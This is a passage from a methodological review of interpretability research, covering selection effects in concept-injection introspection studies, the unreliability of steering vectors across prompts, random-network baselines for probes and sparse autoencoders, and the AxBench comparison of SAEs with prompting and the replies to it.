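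Their percentages also reflect some selection. They kept only the strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at the best layer, so they filtered partly on the outcome. They state this rule and plot the excluded lower strengths in an appendix. They also left out incoherent answers, so if half the answers at some setting were incoherent, a detection rate of 30% would be 15% of all trials.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, searched for the best setting in Gemma3-27B, which was layer 37 of 62 at a strength of 4, and used it for most of their experiments. That is reasonable for studying how an effect works, since it has to be studied where it occurs. Their results on 500 concepts also show why two concepts are too few. They split the concepts at a detection rate of 32%. The 242 above that rate averaged about 66%, and the 258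 below it averaged about 9%. Two concepts drawn at random would both come from the weaker group about 27% of the time.

A single detection rate for a model doesn't show how much the result depends on the injected concept or on the wording of the prompt, which can matter even more. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a model's sensitivity to an injection from 0.3% to 39.9% by giving it accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

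Other teams accept that models answer "yes" more often after an injection but dispute the reason. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The best reached 97.3% accuracy, but the average was 56% and 32 of the 40 were within five points of chance. The injection behind the 97.3% also pushed the model toward "yes" on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The logit difference between "yes" and "no" rose by 3.22 for these questions and by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts. The 97.3% was not luck, so it would almost certainly have held up on new data. Testing on held-out data removes luck from a score, but it can't show whether the score reflects detection of the injection or a general shift toward "yes".

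Hahami and colleagues also found an effect that neither selection nor a tendency to say yes can explain. When they injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, it answered correctly up to 88% of the time. If it had been guessing, its best score across several hundred settings, with 500 answers each, would have been about 15% on average.

The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* shows how the choice of model can change a finding. It covers 14 open models, with 7 layers and 5 injection strengths for each, and measures how much more an injection favours "yes" on the detection question than on unrelated factual questions. The average advantage was 0.01 logits (confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16), but results for single models ranged from −2.83 in Qwen-32B to +4.14 in Qwen-1.7B. Showing only Qwen-1.7B would have suggested strong evidence of introspection, and showing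 only Qwen-32B would have suggested the reverse.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, handled selection more carefully. They searched layers and strengths with 500 samples per combination, then reran the best setting with 250 new samples per concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, Gemma3-27B largely did, and Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. They then changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama and Qwen3 often reported this as an injected thought too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought.

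Singh and colleagues tried two wordings and, for each model, showed the one on which it best reproduced Lindsey's result. This selection suits their claim because they were testing whether models that pass the original test also pass a harder one, so they needed models that passed the original. They conclude that passing the original test doesn't establish introspection, but they don't claim that the models lack it.

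The replications make it unlikely that Lindsey's 20% resulted from choosing the best layer. Several open models also report injections at well-chosen settings, and they rarely or never report one when nothing was injected. The size of the effect depends heavily on the layer, concept and prompt. The case that the effect is introspection is much weaker than the case that it exists.

### When a chosen example is enough

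Lindsey's paper opens with striking transcripts that he calls "intentionally cherry-picked", though he says such examples were not especially hard to find. According to a footnote, he chose the prompts behind the vectors and the injection strengths but not the responses, which were the model's most likely output each time. He also shows failures, including one in which the model denies detecting a thought and then remarks that the ocean remains calm.

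*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an earlier Anthropic study, is similarly open about its examples. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers, using attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features are active on one prompt and how they influence each other and the output. The paper reports that the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the case studies are the successes. A reader who took the case studies as typical would expect the method to work nearly every time. The success rate could be even lower than a quarter on prompts that someone else picked, since researchers tend to try prompts that look promising.

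Chosen examples are still legitimate evidence for some claims. One well-tested case is enough to show that a model *can* plan a rhyme before writing the line or notice an injected concept, and a random sample might consist mostly of uninformative failures. A detailed example also gives other researchers something specific to check. But one example can't support a claim that models usually do this, or that the method will work on the next prompt.

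Even a paper claiming only that an effect exists needs to report the number of attempts, because some successes happen by chance. If a model names the right concept by accident once in 1,000 trials, 5,000 trials will produce about five impressive transcripts. Some accidental matches are much more likely than that. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. A transcript in which a researcher injects "apple" and the model reports an apple would therefore be weak evidence that the model can identify injected concepts.

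Researchers who showcase an example should therefore report how many cases they tried, how they chose this one, the success rate on cases nobody selected by hand, and how often they saw apparent successes when there was nothing to find. For an injection transcript, the caption could read, "This is one of 10 successes in 50 trials with randomly chosen words, at the layer and strength that worked best. There were no detections in 100 trials without an injection."

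## What can an average steering curve leave out?

Averaging over hundreds of prompts avoids relying on a hand-picked example, but it can hide large differences between those prompts. A typical steering plot shows steering strength on the horizontal axis, from negative values that should suppress a behaviour to positive values that should encourage it. The vertical axis shows a score for the behaviour, averaged over the test prompts. If steering works, the curve rises from left to right.

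Suppose a researcher tests ten prompts and scores each by the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't. At a steering strength of 1, this difference rises by 2 on six prompts and falls by 1 on the other four. The mean change is (6 × 2 − 4 × 1) / 10 = +0.8. The average curve would look the same if every prompt had moved by +0.8, so it doesn't show that steering moved 40% of the prompts the wrong way.

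Error bars don't necessarily reveal this, because they usually show the uncertainty of the mean, which shrinks as the researcher adds prompts. With 500 prompts in the same proportions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.93. A reader could easily take such a narrow interval as a sign that the vector works reliably.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied steering on individual prompts in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages activation differences over pairs of examples. Each pair repeats a multiple-choice question, once with answer A filled in and once with B, and only one of the answers shows the behaviour. They applied this method to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 datasets that covered personality traits, political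 and ethical views, and attitudes such as a wish to avoid being shut down.

They measured the average logit difference, $m(\lambda)$, at seven strengths $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. They call its slope the steerability. For these seven strengths, the slope is

$$\frac{\sum_\lambda \lambda\, m(\lambda)}{\sum_\lambda \lambda^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_\lambda \lambda\, m(\lambda).$$

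A single slope leaves out the curve's shape. A slope of 1 could mean the score changes by one logit per unit of strength in both directions, or that it rises by two logits per unit for positive strengths and doesn't change for negative ones. If the vertical axis shows probability, a straight line is an even rougher summary, because *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds that a concept's probability follows an S-shaped curve as the strength grows. Tan's team used logits partly because they expected logits to behave more linearly, and the overall trends held when they changed the range of strengths.

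The slope of the average curve is the average of the individual prompts' slopes, so it doesn't show how widely those slopes vary. In every dataset Tan and colleagues tested, the individual slopes covered a wide range and some were negative. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the prompts.

That share is hard to interpret without the sizes of the changes. A vector that does almost nothing will also push about half the prompts the wrong way, by tiny amounts. If the changes are normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, 46% of them are negative. The datasets with the most wrong-way prompts tended to have a low median slope, so many of their average curves would probably have looked weak anyway. But in some of these datasets the prompts formed two clusters, one with positive slopes and one with negative, which suggests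 something more systematic than a weak vector.

The answer format was part of the cause. The team had balanced the letters in training, so that A and B showed the behaviour equally often, but the models were still easier to steer towards the behaviour when it had one letter rather than the other, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". The ten-prompt example could arise if the vector added 0.5 in favour of the behaviour and 1.5 in favour of whichever answer had the letter B. Prompts on which B shows the behaviour would then move by +2, and prompts on which A shows it would move by −1. With six of the first kind and four of the second, the mean would be +0.8, but with balanced letters it would be +0.5. Balancing the test set removes the letter effect from the mean but not from the individual prompts. In some of the 40 datasets, the answer format explained much of the variation between prompts,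 while in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

### An illusion of population statistics

The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* makes the argument more generally. If an intervention has the expected effect on one set of prompts but not on another, the average over both can still move as predicted, making the hypothesis seem true of all the prompts. The author had run into this twice. On a dataset about belief in gun rights, the average rose smoothly with steering strength, although a significant fraction of the examples moved the other way. In the other case, an SAE feature seemed important for the indirect-object task when averaged over all the prompts, but it was involved only in sentences that mention the repeated name first, such as "John and Mary … John".

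One reply said that this was unsurprising, because every explanation calculated from a model's behaviour on a chosen dataset has the same weakness, and researchers had already shown it for integrated gradients and several other methods. Another asked whether the circuit the author had found was spurious, and what to measure instead. The author guessed that the circuit wasn't spurious, but had not tested this rigorously. The author recommended reporting the variance alongside the mean, and suggested measuring how much of the variance a suspected cause explains. But the author warned that testing one cause after another, or removing prompts until the variance shrinks, could become p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a good result.

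Variance helps, but it doesn't show the direction of the changes. If all ten changes in the example were 4 larger (+6 and +3 instead of +2 and −1), the variance would be the same, but no prompt would move the wrong way. A histogram of the changes would show the difference.

Braun's 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reported the share of prompts that steering moved in the wrong direction. Braun tested contrastive activation addition (CAA) on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. For all datasets combined, it was 29–43%, depending on the setup, even though the average effect was positive.

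Braun also looked for signs in the training data that a vector would be unreliable. For each pair of answers, he compared the direction of the difference between their activations with that of the final vector. Datasets in which these directions agreed more closely had larger steering effects and fewer prompts that steering moved the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were further apart along the vector, relative to their spread. Researchers can check both before steering, but the checks only predict which datasets will be unreliable and don't identify the individual prompts. Rewriting the training prompts didn't solve the problem. The seven kinds Braun tried gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

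### Answer letters and free text

These studies measured the model's preference between two answer tokens, but in practice people want to steer what a model writes. Tan's team acknowledged this difference, but said free text is hard to score objectively and that earlier work had found the two measures generally correlated.

A good multiple-choice result may reflect the answers' letters rather than their meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. In training, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. With the same labels at test time, steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer by 4.63 relative to the answer it was meant to move away from. The researchers then relabelled the answers so that A meant expected, B taboo and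 C normal. Steering now lowered the score for the target meaning by 0.33 but still raised the score for the letter that used to stand for it by 3.00, so most of the original gain had come from the letters.

On another dataset, about whether actions are good, okay or bad, steering followed the meaning more than the letters. The choice of layer may explain some of the difference, because Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers on this dataset and about three quarters of the way through the model on the first. When they compared layers on the first dataset, the letter effect appeared mainly in the later ones. Tan's team steered Llama at layer 13 of 32 and balanced the letters during training, so their vectors may be less prone to following the letters.

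*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested whether multiple-choice results carry over to free text. Raj used CAA to steer four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, choosing layers and strengths on multiple-choice questions. The average gain in probability was 0.124 on new multiple-choice questions, nearly the same as the 0.125 on the questions used for selection. For three behaviours, the models also answered 24 open-ended prompts each. Another language model, which wasn't told how the model had been steered, scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4.

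| Behaviour | Steered against | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose when steered up and fell when steered down, as intended. Refusal fell when steered down but didn't rise when steered up. Hallucination rose when steered either way, so a straight line through its three scores would have a slope of zero, as if steering had done nothing. Raj notes that nobody checked the scores against human judgments.

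Multiple-choice tests may still be useful for choosing between steering methods, even if they overstate how well the methods work. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) used GPT-4 to rate free-text answers from 1 to 10, and found that the method that did best on multiple-choice questions also did best in free text on most datasets. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation using open-ended text and likelihoods, in which CAA was less effective for a variety of behaviours than earlier reports had claimed.

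### Success without fluency

Strong steering can make a model's text incoherent. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that a language model used as a judge can wrongly score such text as a success, for example by counting nonsense as hallucination, so its evaluation scores coherence separately. The invented numbers below show why both scores are needed, and why they should come from the same answers.

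| Steering strength | Answers showing the behaviour | Coherent answers | Answers that could be both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 98% | 18–20% |
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 45–50% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 40–60% |
| 8 | 90% | 20% | 10–20% |

A plot of only the second column would make 8 look like the best strength, although at most a fifth of the answers at that strength are both coherent and on target. The two averages aren't enough to tell whether 2 or 4 is better, because that depends on whether the judge counted the incoherent answers as successes.

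Steering can also reduce a model's general ability while leaving its text readable. Raj limited how much accuracy a steered model could lose on three general benchmarks, then chose the strength with the largest effect within that limit for each combination of model, behaviour and direction. With a limit of 1 percentage point, the best permitted choice was not to steer in 32 of 56 cases. In the other 24, steering nearly always still worked on new data, but only 9 also stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 cases both worked on new data and stayed within the limit, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did. The strict limit may make steering look worse than it is, because Raj counted a case as passing only if the lower end of the confidence interval stayed within the limit.

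Even the settings chosen under the 3-point limit hurt performance on tests that Raj had not used to choose them. The models assigned about 6% less probability on average to the correct next token in ordinary text, and their accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell by 10 points. The maths result is noisy, since each test had only 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 drops were statistically clear. In the free-text experiment, Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each never ended. Such exclusions are reasonable, but they remove some of the worst failures from the average, so a figure should state how many there were.

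Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, give examples of how a model's output can change from one steering strength to the next. Using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, they reproduced the basic results of Anthropic's published work on SAE features. One feature responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita". Other features were less predictable. A feature for the effects of coffee on health also produced "coffee" at a strength of 5, but at 6 and 8 the model first wrote about hot tea, and at 8 its grammar began to fail. Steering with a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A curve counting mentions of tennis would be flat between 0 and 1, even though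 steering had already changed the answer.

A curve for the intended topic can also miss unintended effects. One feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Suppressing it changed "coffin" to "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. Counting only mentions of coffee would have missed this change.

Ronge and colleagues also object to judging steering by general ability alone. Anthropic had described a "sweet spot" of strengths from −5 to 5, within which a model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed. The score might be stable because the features have little effect at those strengths. Some of the coffee features that Ronge and colleagues tested did nothing noticeable until a strength of 10 or more. Their evidence is a set of selected examples with one random seed and short outputs, so it can't show how common these problems are.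 Many small changes to the activations might also cause the switch to soccer. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on steering for safety.

### What does a strength of 2 mean?

The multipliers on the horizontal axis are often hard to compare between curves. The size of the added vector is the multiplier times the length, or norm, of the steering vector, and its effect depends partly on the size of the activation it is added to. Suppose a researcher uses a steering vector with a norm of 10 and a multiplier of 2 at two layers. The added vector has a norm of 20, which is 40% of the activation's norm if the first layer's activation has a norm of 50, but only 10% if the second layer's has a norm of 200. If the second layer's curve is flatter, that layer may matter less for the behaviour, or the added vector may just have been smaller relative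 to the activation.

Activation norms often differ between layers and prompts. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that they grew exponentially with depth in every model it tested. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that they can also vary between prompts at the same layer, especially in Gemma models, so the same steering multiplier can produce a larger change relative to the activation norm for some prompts than for others.

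Several recent papers therefore report relative strength,

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ is the multiplier, $v$ the steering vector and $h$ the activation. Raj divides by the average norm at the layer, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the norm of each activation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses relative strength to compare models of different sizes, because larger models tend to have larger norms.

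Steering strengths that are equal relative to the activation norm may still not be equally sensible. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that handles text and images, chose not to use the norm as its unit of strength. The norms at the layers it used were about 244 to 391, but the average difference between fearful and neutral examples was only 33 to 59. One unit would have been roughly seven times that difference, and probably large enough to make the output incoherent. Tan's team had a similar reason for leaving the length of their vectors unchanged. A CAA vector is an average difference between real activations, so a multiplier of 1 means a shift of about that size at any layer.

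In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the same relative steering strength had different effects two layers apart in a small model. The paper multiplied each strength by the layer's activation norm, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The push was therefore 2.5 times as large in absolute terms at layer 24, where the text became incoherent. The paper attributes the incoherence to the larger push, but depth could also play a part. Readers can convert between relative and absolute strength if a figure gives the multiplier, the vector's norm and the typical activation norm.

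### What a fuller figure shows

The first panel of a fuller steering figure would show one dot per prompt at each strength, with the median and the share of prompts that moved the wrong way. The researcher could colour the dots by answer letter, or by any other factor suspected in advance. In the ten-prompt example, the dots would form two clusters, at +2 and −1, and the colours would show whether the letters explain them. Relative strength belongs on the horizontal axis, with the raw multiplier in the caption.

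A second panel would plot how often free-text answers show the behaviour against how often they are coherent, with one point for each steering strength. With the invented numbers above, the curve would rise almost vertically from 20% to 50% success, with little loss of coherence, then bend sharply as coherence fell to 60% and then 20%. This panel also makes it fairer to compare steering methods, including random vectors of the same length, because readers can compare success at the same level of coherence, whatever units each method uses for strength. A general-ability score could replace coherence, since a steered model can write fluently and still get more maths questions wrong than it did without steering.

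## Do the findings survive stronger baselines?

A steering curve that rises on every prompt doesn't show that the method is good, because a random vector or a sentence added to the prompt might have worked as well. The right baseline depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell whether a film review is positive, and it classifies 80% of new reviews correctly. This figure and the accuracies below are invented.

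| Comparison | Accuracy | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe, trained on shuffled labels | 50% | The activations carry information about sentiment |
| Same probe, on a copy of the network with random weights | 74% | The network learned this in training |
| Simpler probe that only compares the average activation for each class | 79% | The more elaborate probe was worth building |
| Asking the model whether the review is positive | 93% | Probing is a good way to classify reviews |

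Shuffled labels and random weights are controls that leave nothing learned for the probe to find. The simpler probe is a rival method, and asking the model classifies the reviews without interpretability. The probe's 80% accuracy looks impressive next to 50%, but much less so next to 74%. Compared with the 93% baseline, the probe is a poor tool for classifying reviews, though the claim about the activations could still be true.

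### Probes on randomized networks

A real version of this example appears in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The researchers trained sentiment probes on BERT's activations for 1,000 film-review sentences, then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. They calculated a p-value by counting the copies that did at least as well as the trained network:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies scoring at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of random copies}}.$$

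If none of 100 copies does as well, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The probe did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT. It did not do significantly better than on the random copies at any layer, though the gap widened in the later layers. The random copies still receive words like "awful", which often reveal a review's sentiment. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that BERT computes the sentiment of a sentence, though it isn't evidence against this.

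Other findings partly survived the same test. Probes for parts of speech did best in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Probes on those layers still beat probes on the random copies, but by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. In the third task, a probe used Pythia-160m's representation of a place's name to predict its latitude and longitude. The researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomized only the layers after them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the model, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones.

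In the final layers, that slight advantage amounted to about 25 standard deviations. The standard deviation is measured across the random copies, which differ little from one another, so a small gain can look enormous. Readers need both numbers, because a plot of explained variance alone would make the trained layers' contribution look minor, while a plot in standard deviations alone would make it look decisive.

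What the researcher randomizes determines what the control can test. A control that keeps the token vectors, as in the geography task, shows what the later layers add to them. Shuffled labels test whether a probe does better than guessing, which is possible even with a random network. Randomly rotating the activations mixes the neurons together but preserves everything a linear probe can read, so it cannot test a linear probe's result but is a good control for a claim that individual neurons are meaningful. Rotation and shuffled labels each require at most one pass through the model, so compute is rarely a good reason to leave them out.

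### SAE features in random transformers

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether another language model can describe its features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on text that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in a set of passages activate the feature.

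They scored these judgments by AUROC, the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher score than an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but the random versions did worse in the smallest. The scores were near chance in another control, which gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

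The difference between the two controls suggests that the descriptions pick up on individual words. A network with random weights still starts from the same vector each time it reads the same word, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and "activates on the word *bridge*" describes it accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens, but the description score didn't reflect this difference.

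Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. They cite an earlier study in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't correspond to any single token, so a random network can't pass it on from its input as easily.

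### Random dictionaries and random directions

Another control keeps the trained language model and randomizes part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature its direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values. In a third version, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

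The paper's abstract reports that its baselines nearly tie with ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. These results come mainly from the soft-frozen version, which is a weak control because it can still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point. That is far above the cosine of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions.

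Fixing the directions completely reduced performance more than soft-freezing them. With about 160 active features, one SAE design explained 85% of the variance when fully trained, 79% when soft-frozen and 58% with fixed random directions. The fact-editing test tries to change one attribute of a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.72–0.74 and the one with fixed random directions scored 0.57–0.62. The SAE with fixed directions therefore kept roughly 30–50% of the fully trained SAE's gain over 0.5. That is still a large share for untrained directions, but the encoder had learned when to use them.

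In one test, a classifier that used only the most relevant feature for a concept was 70% accurate with either trained directions or fixed random ones. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, which is the selection effect again.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly which features the SAEs recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

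Steering experiments need a random control too. Suppose a steering vector raises the share of answers that show some behaviour from 10% to 45%. The researcher tries 100 random vectors of the same length at the same layer, and the best reaches 28%. By the formula above, p is about 0.01. If several random vectors had reached 45%, the effect would come more from disturbing the model than from the chosen direction.

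Random vectors can be too weak a baseline. Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and a vector drawn uniformly from all directions mostly points where they vary little. Korznikov and colleagues also used a fairer control, drawing random directions that followed the activations' pattern of variation. Even then, beating random vectors shows that a direction matters but doesn't show what it means. For example, a vector that favours the letter B would beat random vectors on a multiple-choice test.

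### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with simpler methods and with prompting. It tests concept detection and steering at two layers in each of two Gemma models, giving eight tasks with 500 concepts each. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, a steered model has to follow an unrelated instruction fluently and still mention the bridge.

A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

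$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

and it is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. One rated 2, 2 and 0 scores nothing, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. This rule prevents a method from scoring well by repeating "bridge" endlessly. Wu and colleagues also chose each steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
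|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The lowest score above zero is 1, so the SAE average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of SAE answers scored zero. Prompting's average means that at least 44% of its answers scored above zero. Difference of means, the usual way to compute a steering vector, steered better than SAEs but far worse than prompting.

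The detection results also show why one simple baseline may not be enough. Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples raised its score from 0.695 to 0.917, but counting words, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914. Good detection didn't guarantee good steering either, since the linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst steering methods.

AxBench's steering table doesn't include a random vector as a baseline, so it is hard to tell whether scores around 0.1, such as the linear probe's, reflect any control over the concept.

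### How SAE proponents replied

An SAE feature can fail on AxBench because its direction steers badly or because its label is wrong. AxBench took its concepts from automatically written feature labels on Neuronpedia. The rival methods learned from examples that another language model had written to fit those labels, so a bad label lowered only the SAE's score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe single tokens, and that this partly explains the SAEs' low scores.

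Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. A feature that responds to a concept in the text often does little to make the model write about that concept. To find features that do, they strengthened each one while the model read "In my experience," and checked whether words linked to the feature's direction became more likely. They kept only the features that scored well. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B.

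| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, which is right relative to AxBench's published scores. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, most of the gain came before they filtered anything. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain the higher rerun scores. Competing methods' scores might also have changed in a rerun, so the comparison with ReFT-r1 is uncertain.

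The filter also changes which concepts count toward the SAE's score, while the competing methods were scored on every concept. In a separate sample of features, a threshold ten times lower than the strictest one removed about 60% of them. If a filter keeps 40% of the concepts and the SAE averages 0.5 on those, its score over all the concepts is 0.2 when a missing feature counts as zero. The filter does select better features, though, since removing the same number at random brought no significant improvement in another of Arad and colleagues' experiments. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports higher AxBench steering scores on three models after choosing features differently.

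In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels with tags that users had given posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". They ran the posts through Gemma-2-9B and looked for features whose activity matched the tags. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each of 11 forums and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, the SAE features steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench's published result, but overall they still steered less well than prompting.

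Their labels were also easier. Prompting scored higher on them than on the Neuronpedia labels, and LoRA might have too, but they took its score from the original benchmark. Better labels seem to explain much of the SAEs' improvement, because the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating, the only one of the three ratings that depends on the label.

The replies show that some SAE features steer well when researchers find the right ones. AxBench tests a harder problem, which is also the one faced by anyone who needs to steer a model towards a particular concept: the concept is given, and the SAE may have no good feature for it.

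### Do SAEs add anything to a researcher's toolkit?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding SAE probes improves classification for a researcher who already has ordinary probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained the ordinary probes directly on the model's activations, using five standard methods, and the SAE probes on a small number of SAE features.

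They call their test a "quiver of arrows". For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding an option can make results worse if it scores best on the validation data by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when data was scarce or unbalanced, since a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers, but they found no average improvement there either. SAE probes also didn't beat ordinary ones when some training labels were wrong, or when the test examples differed from the training examples, such as by being in another language.

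SAE features come with descriptions, which can help explain a probe's mistakes. One probe for detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence used eight features, one of which apparently responded to objects and materials from scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on altered test examples by 0.024. SAEs also seemed useful for finding misleading cues and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results.

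AxBench and the probing study both start with a named concept and labelled examples. SAEs need neither, so these tests provide little evidence about how well SAEs find things nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study that used SAEs to find unwanted features in a model trained to predict human preferences, and another that used them to find and remove bias in classifiers. They note that each study examined a single case, with baselines of varying quality. The random-transformer results matter for this use too, because without labels to check against, researchers may rely on descriptions that would have looked just as convincing in an untrained model.

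Prompting is also the wrong baseline for some claims. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" by comparison. They think steering has little use in products but is still useful for checking labels, because steering with a feature labelled "baseball" should make the model write about baseball. The label can be right even if prompting works better.

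### Were neurons readable all along?

The model's own neurons are another simple baseline for SAEs. Researchers turned to SAEs partly because neurons seemed polysemantic, each responding to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The 2025 paper *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that the units of the model's feed-forward blocks, which it calls key-value memories, are almost as interpretable as SAE features.

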